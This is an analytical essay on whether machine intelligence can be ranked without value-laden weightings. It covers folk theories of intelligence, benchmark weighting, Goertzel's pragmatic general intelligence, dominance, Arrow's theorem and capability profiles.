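In 1981, Robert Sternberg and his colleagues published a study of how people in the United States understand intelligence. They asked 186 people in a library, a supermarket and a train station to list intelligent and unintelligent behaviour. Other people then rated how typical each behaviour was of an ideally intelligent person. Laypeople's answers formed three groups: practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. Social competence included admitting mistakes, having a social conscience and being on time for appointments.

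Shih-ying Yang and Sternberg asked several hundred people in Taiwan similar questions in a 1997 study. General cognitive ability was again important, but so were understanding other people and understanding oneself. The answers also included knowing when to show one's intelligence and when not to.

In a 2001 paper, Elena Grigorenko and her colleagues described ideas of intelligence among the Luo people in a Kenyan village. They found four relevant terms. *Rieko* refers mainly to knowledge and skill, *luoro* to respect and other social qualities, *paro* to thinking and initiative, and *winjo* to understanding how to handle practical problems. When people in the village rated children on these qualities, only the ratings for *rieko* correlated with Western intelligence tests and with school marks in English and mathematics.

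These studies show that people associate different qualities with intelligence, but not necessarily that they define it differently. People may consider punctuality a sign of intelligence rather than part of it, just as grey hair is typical of wise people without being part of wisdom. The findings also depend on translation, because if *luoro* means "respect", the Luo may value both intelligence and respect, as many English speakers do. Someone who thinks intelligence is a natural quantity can also reply that popular opinion doesn't determine what intelligence is, any more than it determines what heat is.

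A story from Liberia avoids part of the translation problem, because the disagreement is about how to do one task. The psychologist Joseph Glick reported that researchers asked Kpelle adults to sort twenty objects into groups. The researchers expected an intelligent person to put foods with foods and tools with tools. One man put the knife with the orange because the knife cuts it, and said that a wise man would do it that way. When the exasperated researchers asked how a fool would do it, he sorted the objects by type. He could sort them either way, so his first answer showed a different standard, not a missing ability. A scoring rule that gave marks only for sorting by type would not have distinguished the two. This is a story about one man, so it can't show how common his standard was.

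Different standards can also produce different rankings of the same people. In another study from 2001, Sternberg and his colleagues tested 85 children in rural Kenya on their knowledge of herbal medicines used locally to treat common illnesses. Their scores had little correlation with their scores on academic tests, and in some cases the correlation was negative. A village elder who valued medical knowledge could rank the children very differently from a teacher who valued vocabulary.

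A defender of general intelligence could reply that both tests measure knowledge, and that children who spend more time learning about plants have less time for school. Two children might be equally good at learning but have learned different things. To check this, a researcher could teach both something new and see who learned it faster. But the researcher would have to choose what to teach, and one child might learn new words faster while the other learned to recognise new plants faster.

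## If values set the weights, whose values and within what limits?

Researchers who can't find a correct weighting in mathematics, physics or statistics can openly choose one based on what they think matters. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that test-makers already rely on ethical values, whether or not they notice, and should do so deliberately. The paper counts any view about which actions or outcomes are worth pursuing as an ethical value.

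### From IQ tests to benchmarks

Their argument starts from the premise that "intelligent" is a thick term, at least when it describes something people can have more or less of. They add that IQ tests and AI benchmarks have the same structure. Both set standard tasks, measure success at each, and often weight the results to produce a ranking. The comparison is between tests, so it doesn't depend on machines thinking as people do.

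According to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, values enter both kinds of test when someone selects the tasks. Nobody can test everything, so test-makers have to decide which abilities are worth encouraging. SuperGLUE, a 2019 test of language understanding, averages a model's scores on eight tasks. HELM, a later and broader test, includes detecting abusive language. The HELM paper explains that its tasks were chosen for their importance to society and that the list is incomplete.

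Researchers also rely on values when they decide whether a test is *valid*, meaning it measures something real or useful. Psychologists who defend IQ tests by what the scores predict have to choose outcomes that people care about, such as health or success at work. AI researchers often check a model only on new examples from the dataset it was trained on. If they want to know whether it works elsewhere, they have to decide where it should work, such as whether a test of English should cover more than American English.

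The third point is *path dependence*, meaning that early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. If a school gives better teaching to pupils with high IQ scores, those pupils may do better later, which will make the scores look more predictive than they were. Similarly, benchmarks that suit neural networks attract money and researchers to them, and the networks then improve. In GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, seven of the eight tasks involved matching sequences of text. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask how much this helped transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots.

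They conclude that value-neutral benchmarks are neither possible nor desirable. They think neutrality would be undesirable partly because mistakes can cause harm. Someone who approves a program for diagnosing cancer, for example, should demand stronger evidence than someone who approves one for recommending films.

Task selection best supports this conclusion. A test-maker's convenience gives nobody else a reason to accept the result, which answers the objection that test-makers often pick whatever tasks are convenient, as critics say the makers of SuperGLUE did, and that convenience isn't an ethical value. Drawing tasks at random wouldn't help either, because someone would have to write the list and decide whether chess counts as one item or three.

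Path dependence provides less support, because a measure can affect people's lives without depending on their values. If a school closes whenever its classrooms are colder than 10 degrees, the temperature affects how the children spend their day, but it is still a physical fact. The size of path dependence's effect in AI is also unknown. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li admit that nobody knows whether Bayesian models, a rival approach based on probability, would do as well as neural networks with the same investment.

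Their conclusion is also more moderate than it sounds, because they hold that only considerations that bear on the truth should decide the result once researchers have chosen the tasks and standards. For example, a tester who values caution may include a test of caution, but may not raise a cautious model's marks afterwards.

### Choices in defining AGI

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues look for similar choices in definitions of AGI and human-level AI. Some definitions openly favour economic value. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. A system that taught a million children to read for nothing would fail. Other disagreements are less obviously about values:

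| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does physical work count? | Yes, the system should be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | No, mental tasks are enough |
| Does it matter how the system works? | Yes, it should think somewhat as people do | No, only the results matter |
| What should match human intelligence? | A single system, compared with one person | A group of systems, compared with a firm or a society |
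| Does judging goals count? | No, intelligence is skill at reaching any goal | Yes, it includes working out which goals are worth pursuing |
| Which mental tasks matter most? | Language | Logic and mathematics |

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that each definition of intelligence favours a different future for AI. For instance, a definition that counts only skill at reaching given goals encourages companies to build obedient machines, while one that also counts the ability to judge goals might encourage them to build machines that can object.

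This confuses the question of which abilities are worth building with the question of which abilities make a system intelligent. People can call a machine intelligent without wanting anyone to build it. If weights reflected only what is worth building, a talent for manipulating people would have a weight of zero, but a government that wanted to know which systems were dangerous might give it the most weight. Both weightings reflect what people care about, so a tester who agrees that values should set the weights still has to decide what the measure is for.

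### Mixed claims

Scientists have long studied other value-laden subjects, and their experience may help. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term *mixed claim* for an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement, whether moral, political, aesthetic or about what is good for a person. One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. To measure well-being, a researcher has to decide whether it consists of pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life or good functioning. If values set the weights of an intelligence test, "training on computer code makes language models more intelligent" is also a mixed claim.

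Alexandrova distinguishes mixed claims from other ways in which values affect science. A government may pay for malaria research because it values health, but this doesn't make "mosquitoes spread malaria" a mixed claim. This distinction shows a weak step in *Making Intelligence*. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li support their point about task selection by noting that scientists can't pursue every fact and have to choose the significant ones. Scientists in every field make such choices, and an astronomer's preference for studying Mars doesn't affect its mass. Task selection matters more in an intelligence test because the total score depends on which tasks are selected.

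Alexandrova thinks that mixed claims belong in science but bring two dangers. One is *imposition*, when scientists use a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject. Some eminent economists and psychologists, for instance, proposed measuring a nation's well-being by the balance of its citizens' positive and negative emotions, although citizens might also care about kindness, trust or justice. The other is *inattention*, when scientists don't notice that they have made a value judgement. Alexandrova heard, for example, of a British Treasury economist who insisted that "cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

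She proposes three rules to prevent this. Scientists should state the values behind their measures and acknowledge the alternatives. For an AI index, that would mean reporting that coding counts for a quarter of the total and explaining why.

They should then check whether their claim holds under the rival values. Some measures of child well-being nearly pass this check because they cover conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and closer to other people, which all the main theories regard as good. Claims about income can fail it. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. In the two-test example, the claim that GPT-6 Astra is more intelligent than a program that fails both tests holds under every weighting, but the claim that Astra is more intelligent than Claude Opus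 5 fails if the games get less than about 16% of the weight.

When a claim fails the check, Alexandrova's last rule is to consult the people concerned. Between 2010 and 2012, the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public what a measure of national well-being should cover. The final measure included happiness and life satisfaction as well as life expectancy and education. Alexandrova suggests going further and holding meetings where scholars, researchers, officials and a representative sample of the people affected discuss the options and try to agree. She admits these meetings would be expensive and might not work.

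The British statisticians dealt with disagreement partly by including as many items as they could. This avoids leaving out what some people care about, but it doesn't determine how much each item should count. A government choosing between a policy that makes people happier and one that helps them live longer would still need weights.

### Nagel's reply

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel offered a way to keep value judgements out of scientific results. He distinguished judging how far something meets a standard from approving of the standard. A vet can count a dog's red blood cells and find that it is anaemic without judging that anaemia is bad. In Alexandrova's account of Nagel, the vet is *estimating*, while someone who endorses an ideal and judges things by it is *appraising*. Nagel thought scientists could confine themselves to estimating.

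Alexandrova explains how to turn a mixed claim into an estimate by adding a condition. "Happiness can reduce well-being" becomes "if well-being is good functioning over a whole life, happiness can reduce it". A claim about AI could be "if the games count for 10% and the exam for 90%, Opus 5 beats Astra by 60.3 to 57.8". Someone who thinks the games should count for half can still check the arithmetic and accept that claim.

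Nagel's reply is a good defence of the score, which can be as objective as a decathlon total, but it doesn't justify the weights. "If the games count for half, Astra wins" is just as true, and the two statements don't conflict. To claim without an "if" that one model is more intelligent, someone has to accept one of the conditions. Nagel's reply gives those who think intelligence is a natural quantity no reason to prefer one condition to the others.

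Alexandrova objects that scientists would still have to decide which conditions to study. They could adopt the community's own view of well-being, but members of a community disagree. They could study every view, but there are too many, including the view that well-being is knowledge of God. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers or voters. Alexandrova rejects the last option because value questions keep coming up during research, and because scientists learn things that help answer them. For instance, what psychologists know about children in orphanages is a reason to regard attachment as part of a child's well-being.

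Studying every view on the weights is easier for a composite score than for well-being. With two tests, the crossing point of 16% summarises the ranking under every possible weighting. But it covers only the tests already run, so it can't show what the ranking would be if a third test were included.

AI testers also have to make value judgments, such as whether a model that declines to answer should score better than one that answers wrongly, and whether a correct answer that costs $1,000 should get full marks. A defender of Nagel can reply that the tester may add these decisions to the condition, however long it becomes. This reply seems right, and testers can still make recommendations based on what they have learned. For example, a tester who has seen confident errors mislead users can recommend a penalty for such errors, and readers can see both the penalty and the reason for it.

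### Pragmatic general intelligence

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel put such conditions into a formula. In 2002, he was looking for a title for a book about powerful AI with broad abilities, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recount. Goertzel later adapted Legg and Hutter's measure in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). He wanted a measure that suited people and practical AI systems, which can do many things but specialise in particular environments and goals. Leaving out the time allowed for each goal, an agent's *pragmatic general intelligence* is:

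Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g)

- π is the agent and μ is an environment, as in universal intelligence, while g is a goal. The sum covers every combination of environment and goal.
- ν(μ) (nu) is the weight of the environment.
- γ(g, μ) (gamma) is the weight of the goal in that environment.
- V(π, μ, g) is how well the agent can be expected to achieve the goal there.

Suppose 70% of a company's delivery robots will work in warehouses and 30% in hospitals. Speed has 60% of the weight in a warehouse and 10% in a hospital, and safety has the rest. Across all the robots, speed then has 45% of the weight (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1) and safety has 55%. Robot A scores 0.9 for speed and 0.5 for safety in both places, while robot B scores 0.5 and 0.8. Robot A's overall score is higher, at 0.68 to robot B's 0.665.

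If half of the robots actually work in hospitals, B leads by 0.695 to 0.64. B also leads, by 0.686 to 0.652, if the original figure of 70% is right but safety should count for half in a warehouse. The company can settle the first question by counting robots, but the second requires a judgment about how much speed is worth giving up for safety. One advantage of Goertzel's formula is that a tester can keep these questions separate.

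Universal intelligence has no separate weight for goals, since the rewards are part of the environment. The program for a chess environment that rewards winning is about as long as the program for one that rewards losing, so the two environments have similar weights. With Goertzel's formula, a tester can give the goal of losing a weight close to zero because hardly anyone wants to lose on purpose.

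But Goertzel's formula doesn't rank anything until someone sets the weights. If chess has all the weight, Deep Blue can score very high, as it can on Hibbard's chess machine. Goertzel accounts for this with a separate measure of how general a system is. The bias toward chess is also easy to see in the weights, whereas on Hibbard's machine it is hidden in the computer's design.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) give universal intelligence as an example of a definition wrongly presented as neutral. This is only partly fair, because a weighting can be arbitrary without expressing anyone's values, as it would be if a tester chose the weights at random. But an official who used those weights to award a contract would be rewarding some skills more than others, and would owe the losing companies a better reason than that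 the weights were random.

### Choosing the weights that win

A developer that states its weights can still choose them to favor its own model. Suppose three developers each have a model that scores 90 on one test and 60 on the other two, and each model is best at a different test. If a developer gives half the weight to its model's best test and a quarter to each of the others, its model beats both rivals by 75 to 67.5. All three developers can then advertise their own model as the most intelligent, even though none of them has left out a test or hidden a weight and every score is objective in Nagel's sense.

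A developer can get a similar result by trying several sets of tests and publishing one. If two models are equally good overall, each has an even chance of winning on any one set. With five unrelated sets, the developer has a 97% chance of finding at least one that its model wins. The chance is lower if the sets are related, as most AI benchmarks are. *The Benchmark Lottery*, a 2021 study cited by Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, warned that researchers have an incentive to choose tests that suit their models where they haven't agreed on standard ones.

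A developer can also use different standards for different purposes. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that press reports in December 2024 described an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* that values guide research illegitimately when they drive it towards a predetermined conclusion. Her main example of legitimate guidance is feminist research on divorce. Researchers who thought that divorce could bring growth as well as loss had a reason to study how people coped long afterwards. Their values led them to ask whether people had grown, but they could still have found that people hadn't.

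By this test, a company that picks its weights after seeing the scores has done something wrong, even if it publishes them. Fixing the weights in advance would help, but a company that has spent a year training its next model to code can announce beforehand that coding will count for half the score and be fairly sure the model will score well.

But a company hasn't necessarily cheated just because its weights favour its own model. It may build coding agents and weight coding heavily for the same reason, that it sincerely thinks coding is the most useful skill. A better check is whether the company would accept its own reasons if a rival were ahead. If it says that coding matters because so much other work depends on software, it should keep the same weight when another company's model becomes the best at coding. Outsiders can test this by watching whether the weights change whenever the leader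 does.

### Legitimate weights

A weighting can be honest and still reflect only one person's preference, and often that is enough. Someone buying a laptop can value battery life above everything else without asking anyone's permission. But if a government required a licence for every AI model above a certain score, the weights behind that score would affect companies and the public, who had never agreed to them. Political *legitimacy* depends partly on whether those who hold power can justify it to the people they hold it over. It seems reasonable to require more justification for a weighting the more it affects other people.

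Testers can take ready-made weights from wages, psychologists' lists of human abilities or the harm a skill could do. But choosing one of these sources is also a value judgement, so it needs the same justification as choosing the weights directly.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that publishing the reasons for a definition of AGI isn't enough, because most people can't work out the alternatives. They draw on the philosopher Ahmad Elabbar's work on the UN climate panel's reports. Developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of the panel's summary for policymakers, and many readers don't know enough about carbon accounting to suggest other methods. Weights are easier to change than carbon accounts, since a website could let visitors set their own. But a visitor who has never seen the questions in Humanity's Last Exam can't easily judge whether it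 should count for 20% or 60%.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore want the people whom AI affects to help decide what it should be. They mention elected representatives and citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of ordinary people debates an issue, and they accept that such decisions also need experts.

A fair procedure can justify using a weighting without showing that it is correct. Suppose two cities hold equally good assemblies to choose robots for their hospitals, and one gives more weight to speed and the other to safety. Each city has a good reason to follow its own assembly, and neither has made a mistake about the robots. But a visitor from a third city has no reason to accept either ranking as the true order of intelligence.

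The people taking part also need a rule for combining their views, and the choice of rule can change the result. Suppose three groups are weighting ARC-AGI-3 against Humanity's Last Exam. Two give ARC-AGI-3 10% of the weight, and the third gives it 60%. If each group votes for the model its own weights favour, Opus 5 wins by two votes to one. If the groups average their weights, ARC-AGI-3 counts for about 27%, and Astra wins.

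In their 2025 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals instead of AGI, and involve more communities and academic fields in choosing them. They concede that someone might produce a definition of AGI that avoids the problems they describe, but they doubt that a single goal for the whole field could leave enough room for different values. They suggest supporting and benefiting human beings as a common goal if researchers do want one. Few people would object to that, but it gives no way to compare a benefit to one group with a benefit to another. A hospital that can afford only one AI system will still have to decide how many minutes of a nurse's time are worth one more correct diagnosis.

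## What can be said about machine intelligence without choosing a weighting?

If one AI system is both slower and less accurate than another at the same price, a hospital can reject it without deciding how many minutes of a nurse's time one more correct diagnosis is worth. In cases like this, a tester can compare systems without choosing weights, and several methods extend the idea to harder cases.

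### Better at everything

One system *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. If "more intelligent" meant "dominates", nobody would have to choose weights, but many pairs of systems could not be ranked. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are one such pair, since each scores higher on one of the two tests.

An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent dominates it. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent is, even one that does nothing, when the tasks include all computable environments.

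They start their proof by supposing the opposite, for example that a skilled agent dominates the idle one. The skilled agent must then earn more in some environment, so it must act in some round where the idle agent does nothing. Say this first happens in round eleven. Leike and Hutter then describe a "buddy environment" for the idle agent, which replays the observations and rewards of the first ten rounds, so both agents behave as before. An agent that does nothing in round eleven gets the full reward in every round from then on, and any other agent gets none. The idle agent earns more in this environment, so the skilled agent doesn't dominate it.

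The program for a buddy environment only has to store a few rounds and one action, so leaving out complicated environments doesn't help much. Leike and Hutter note that the proof also works for much smaller classes of environments.

Dominance is more useful on a short list of real tests, because none of them rewards an agent for doing nothing. The table shows the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems dominates the other, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and every pair of tests is equally correlated.

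| Correlation between tests | 2 tests | 10 tests | 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 46% | 27% |

The benchmarks in Zhu's study of language models had an average correlation of 0.79. With ten tests like those, we could rank nearly half of all pairs of models without choosing any weights, because one model would do at least as well as the other on every test.

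Dominance also partly avoids the problem of how to count tasks. If one system is better at chess openings, middlegames and endgames, it makes no difference whether chess is one task or three. But if the other system is better at endgames, splitting chess into three tasks can remove the dominance. In the extreme case, each question is a separate task, and a model that answers 99 questions out of 100 doesn't dominate one that answers only the remaining question.

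### Tasks as voters

A tester could put more pairs in order by treating tasks as voters and ranking one system above another if it does better on most of them. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tried this with the results of language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. They compared the models' accuracy, speed and length of output, and gave each measure one vote. A task includes its scoring rule, so these are three tasks even though the questions are the same. Three of the models had these results in formal logic:

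| Place | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) |
| Second | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (1.17) |
| Third | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A majority vote among the three measures therefore produces a cycle, in which every model loses to another and none comes first. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for human voters in 1785. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such cycles using different sets of three measures and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects.

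In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a rule combines the rankings on two or more tasks into an overall ranking of three or more systems. One might want the rule to meet these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings and never produces a cycle.
- If one system ranks above another on every task, it also ranks above it overall.
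- The order of two systems depends only on how those two compare on each task, and not on any other system.
- No single task always determines the overall order.

*Arrow's theorem* states that no rule can meet all of these conditions. Majority voting can produce cycles. Ranking systems by their average place avoids cycles, but the order of two systems can then depend on a third. In the subject of world history, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models this way, and Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others, faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus therefore dropped a place on speed while GPT-3.5 did not. In the new overall ranking, GPT-3.5 was fourth and Claude 3 Opus fifth, although neither model's own results had changed. Gordienko and colleagues found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

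Composite scores avoid Arrow's theorem because they use the size of each lead, not just the order. But to combine leads on different tests, a tester has to choose weights that set how many points of translation make up for one point of chess.

Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic than Arrow's theorem might suggest, because real rankings don't take every possible form. One helpful pattern is *single-peakedness*, where the models can be arranged in a line so that, on each measure, results get worse in either direction from the best model. Majority voting then never produces a cycle if the number of measures is odd. For example, in questions about human ageing, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and another version of GPT-4 had the shortest output. The model with the shortest output came second on the other two measures, so it beat each rival by two votes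 to one.

Majority voting is most reliable when the measures are nearly the same, because they disagree least. With three measures of accuracy, it never produced a cycle. With accuracy, speed and length, it gave a consistent ranking in 81% of cases, compared with about 67% when Gordienko and colleagues generated rankings at random across all their sets of measures.

Voting also doesn't remove the weights, since giving each task one vote weights them equally. The data include four measures of accuracy that differ mainly in how much extra text or formatting they allow. If a tester uses three of them along with speed and length, the accuracy measures make up three of the five votes and determine the result whenever all three agree.

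When no consistent ranking exists, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other one or, if there is none, a shortlist whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection. Forty gave a full ranking, 21 gave only a winner, and 18 of the other 19 gave a shortlist that left out at least one model. They say users can choose from the shortlist using their own priorities, such as accuracy.

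### An infinite electorate

Arrow's theorem applies only when the number of voters is finite. In 1972, the economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed that some rules can meet all of Arrow's conditions when there are infinitely many voters. Alexander uses their result to compare agents by treating computable and other deterministic environments as the voters.

Each of these rules depends on an *ultrafilter*, which specifies which sets of environments count as a majority. If we call those the winning sets, an ultrafilter has these properties:

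- The empty set is not a winning set.
- Any set that contains a winning set is also a winning set.
- If two sets are winning sets, so is their overlap.
- For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the other environments is a winning set.

The overlap of two ordinary majorities isn't always a majority. In the formal logic example, accuracy and length form a majority, and so do accuracy and time, but their overlap, accuracy alone, doesn't.

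Alexander counts agent A as more intelligent than agent B if the environments in which A earns more reward form a winning set. These comparisons can't form a cycle, because if A beats B on one winning set and B beats C on another, then A beats C wherever the two sets overlap, and the overlap is also a winning set. For any two agents, either one ranks higher or they tie, and adding another agent never changes that result.

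Alexander also proves a result about teams that act as their first member would if the environment's first observation is an even number, and as their second member would if it is odd. If each member of one team is more intelligent than the corresponding member of another, the first team is more intelligent too. This can fail when intelligence is a weighted average of scores. Suppose even and odd environments each have half the weight. One agent scores 0.4 in even environments and 0.9 in odd ones, a second scores the reverse, and their rivals score 0.5 everywhere. Both agents average 0.65, more than their rivals, but a team that uses the first agent in even environments and the second in odd ones scores 0.4, while the rival team scores 0.5.

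However, the same proof shows a weakness of the method. Either the even environments or the odd ones form a winning set, so the team always ties with one of its members, and the other member's results make no difference. If the environments are grouped by the last digit of their number, exactly one of the ten groups is a winning set. If it is the group ending in 7, an agent that does better than another in all of those environments ranks higher, even if it does worse in the other nine groups. Grouping the environments by their last three digits makes the deciding group one of a thousand. Kirman and Sondermann's title refers to this concentration of power as "invisible dictators".

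The theory gives no reason to favour one digit over another. Renumbering the environments turns an ultrafilter that favours 7 into one that favours 3, and the new one has all the required properties. Alexander accepts that different ultrafilters, or different lists of environments, can rank the same agents differently. He treats the ultrafilter as a parameter that stands for many choices, including the tester's attitude to risk. For example, an agent might stop playing once it has earned one point. Stopping can't improve its score if environments never take points away, but it might be wise if they do. Alexander thinks that whether this agent ranks above one that keeps playing should depend on how much risk the tester accepts.

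A tester can't inspect the choice of ultrafilter, because mathematicians have proved that ultrafilters without a single deciding environment exist, but also that nobody can give an explicit example of one. Alexander sees this as partly vindicating scholars who think intelligence can't be defined. With a finite list of tests, no such ultrafilters exist, so one test has to decide everything. That would be a poor measure, because an agent could match another agent's score on that test by ignoring its observations and replaying a recording of the other agent's actions.

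### Profiles instead of ranks

A tester can describe what each system can do without producing a single ranking. Dhar and colleagues explain a 2021 proposal by José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues to plot a system's success against the difficulty of its tasks. Two systems with the same average can have different curves. One might solve every task with a difficulty below 5 and none above it, while another solves half the tasks at every level up to 10. The first is more predictable, because a tester can tell from a task's difficulty whether the system will succeed.

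Dhar and colleagues also calculate a system's generality from the spread of the curve. Generality is higher when the system's successes are concentrated in a narrow range of difficulty. The first system has a generality of 0.31 and the second 0.15. But a system that solves only tasks of difficulty below 1 has a generality of about 3.5, so this number can't rank systems by intelligence. The curve also depends on which tasks the tester includes at each level of difficulty.

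*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, 2026) rates 16,108 questions on 18 scales rather than one. The scales include logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of natural science. A language model, GPT-4o, assigned the ratings from 0 to 5 or more by following written descriptions of each level, and its ratings agreed closely with those of a panel of five people.

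The researchers then tested 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, measured on questions that don't demand a higher level of any other ability. In a preprint of the study, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2025 under the same title, a version of Llama 3.1 had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. The researchers point out that if a tester repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

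This explains some apparently contradictory results. One of DeepSeek's models scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, though both tests are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires only levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, while a hard OlymMATH question requires about 4 or even 5. These levels can be more useful than either percentage for judging whether the model "can reason".

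The ratings can also predict results on new questions. Zhou and colleagues measured how often their method gave a higher chance of success to a question that a model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would achieve 50%. The method averaged 84% on familiar kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This may misdescribe GPT-4o's scores in the preprint, which were 88% on familiar tasks and 85% on new ones. Those scores come from comparing pairs of questions, so neither is the percentage of predictions that were correct.

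If one model has higher abilities than another on all 18 scales, it will probably do better on new mixtures of similar tasks, so dominance between profiles is more informative than dominance on a list of past tests. But often each model is higher on some scales. According to Zhou and colleagues, larger models tend to have more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step do better at logic and social understanding. The profiles don't show whether more knowledge makes up for weaker logic.

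### Do profiles contain weights?

Someone has to choose the scales in a profile, and the choice can affect which differences it shows. Zhou and colleagues use five scales for knowledge and one for spatial reasoning. Averaging all 18 abilities gives knowledge 28% of the weight, but combining the scales into the study's broader groups before averaging gives it 10%. Readers don't have to average the scales, but counting how many each model wins also gives knowledge five times the weight of spatial reasoning.

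Defining the levels of each scale is also a choice. One scale measures everyday knowledge that most people "in a given society" have, so the result can depend on the society. Another estimates how long a competent human would need for a task. These are sensible standards for systems that work with people, but different tasks might be difficult for a machine built for other purposes.

Zhou and colleagues make a smaller decision when they fit the curve from which they calculate each ability. They add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume that every model fails, and give it half the weight in fitting the curve. They also give most levels equal weight, however many questions each has. Such weights are less of a problem than those in a composite score, because they help estimate one ability and don't determine how much that ability matters.

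Defenders of the scales can also reply that facts constrain these choices. A scale that doesn't help predict success is a bad one, whatever the tester values. Predictive power is an advantage of the scales over composite scores, but it may not identify one best set of scales. In the preprint, six of the scales predicted almost as well as the full set. The later article claims that no subset or rival set came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power. Even if that is right, predicting success at office work may require different scales from predicting success at caring for children.

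### Weightings that agree

A tester who wants a ranking can report the range of weightings for which it holds. The ranking of Astra and Opus 5 reverses at a weight of about 16% on the games, so readers can see which order follows from their own weighting. In the special case of dominance, one system never ranks lower, whatever the weighting.

With more than two tests, people who disagree about the weights may still agree on limits for them. Suppose one model is 20 points ahead of its rival on maths, 5 behind on coding and 10 behind on translation, so it doesn't dominate. If everyone agrees that each test should get at least 30% of the weight, the model still ranks higher under every acceptable weighting. To check this, a tester only has to give the remaining 10% to each test in turn. The model leads by 3.5 points if maths gets it, 1 point if coding does and 0.5 if translation does, and every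 other acceptable weighting gives a lead between 0.5 and 3.5 points.

Calculating the share of all weightings that favour a model requires a weighting of the weightings, which brings back the problem with the principle of indifference that reporting the limits avoids. If every combination of three weights is equally likely, the model in this example wins with 53% of them. If a tester instead chooses the weight of maths first, with all values from 0% to 100% equally likely, and then divides the rest between the other tests at random, the model wins 73% of the time.

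Considering every weighting can also rule out systems that can't be ruled out by dominance alone. Suppose model A scores 100 and 0 on two tests, model B scores 0 and 100, and model C scores 45 on both. Neither A nor B dominates C, but under any weighting at least one of them has a composite score of 50 or more, while C's is always 45, so C never comes first. This result depends on combining the scores with an ordinary weighted average. A hospital that needs some competence at both tasks might reasonably choose C.

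A ranking can change with the sample of questions as well as with the weights. Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the exam questions and ranked the models again by accuracy, speed and length. Where there had been a consistent ranking, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%. A claim about which model is best can therefore be safer than a claim about the full ranking.

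### Decisions that need one number

A company with several models can use their profiles to predict which one is most likely to answer a particular question correctly, and send the question to that model. It doesn't need to know which is the most intelligent. A regulator can set a separate limit for each dangerous skill, so that a model's weakness in chemistry doesn't make up for its strength in hacking. Setting those limits requires value judgements, but not a decision about how to weigh chemistry against hacking.

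A hospital that can afford only one system has to weigh different strengths against each other, unless one system dominates the rest. But if the staff agree that accuracy should count for 60% to 80% of the total score, and the same system scores highest throughout that range, they can buy it without agreeing on an exact weight. They need to narrow the range only if the top system changes within it.

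Even when one system outscores another on every test, how much more intelligent it is depends on the weights. If there are two tests and it leads by 20 points on one and 2 on the other, its lead in the weighted average can be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. A government that wants to pay developers for each point of progress, or a researcher who wants to plot machine intelligence as a single line on a graph, therefore has to choose weights even when nobody disputes which system is better.
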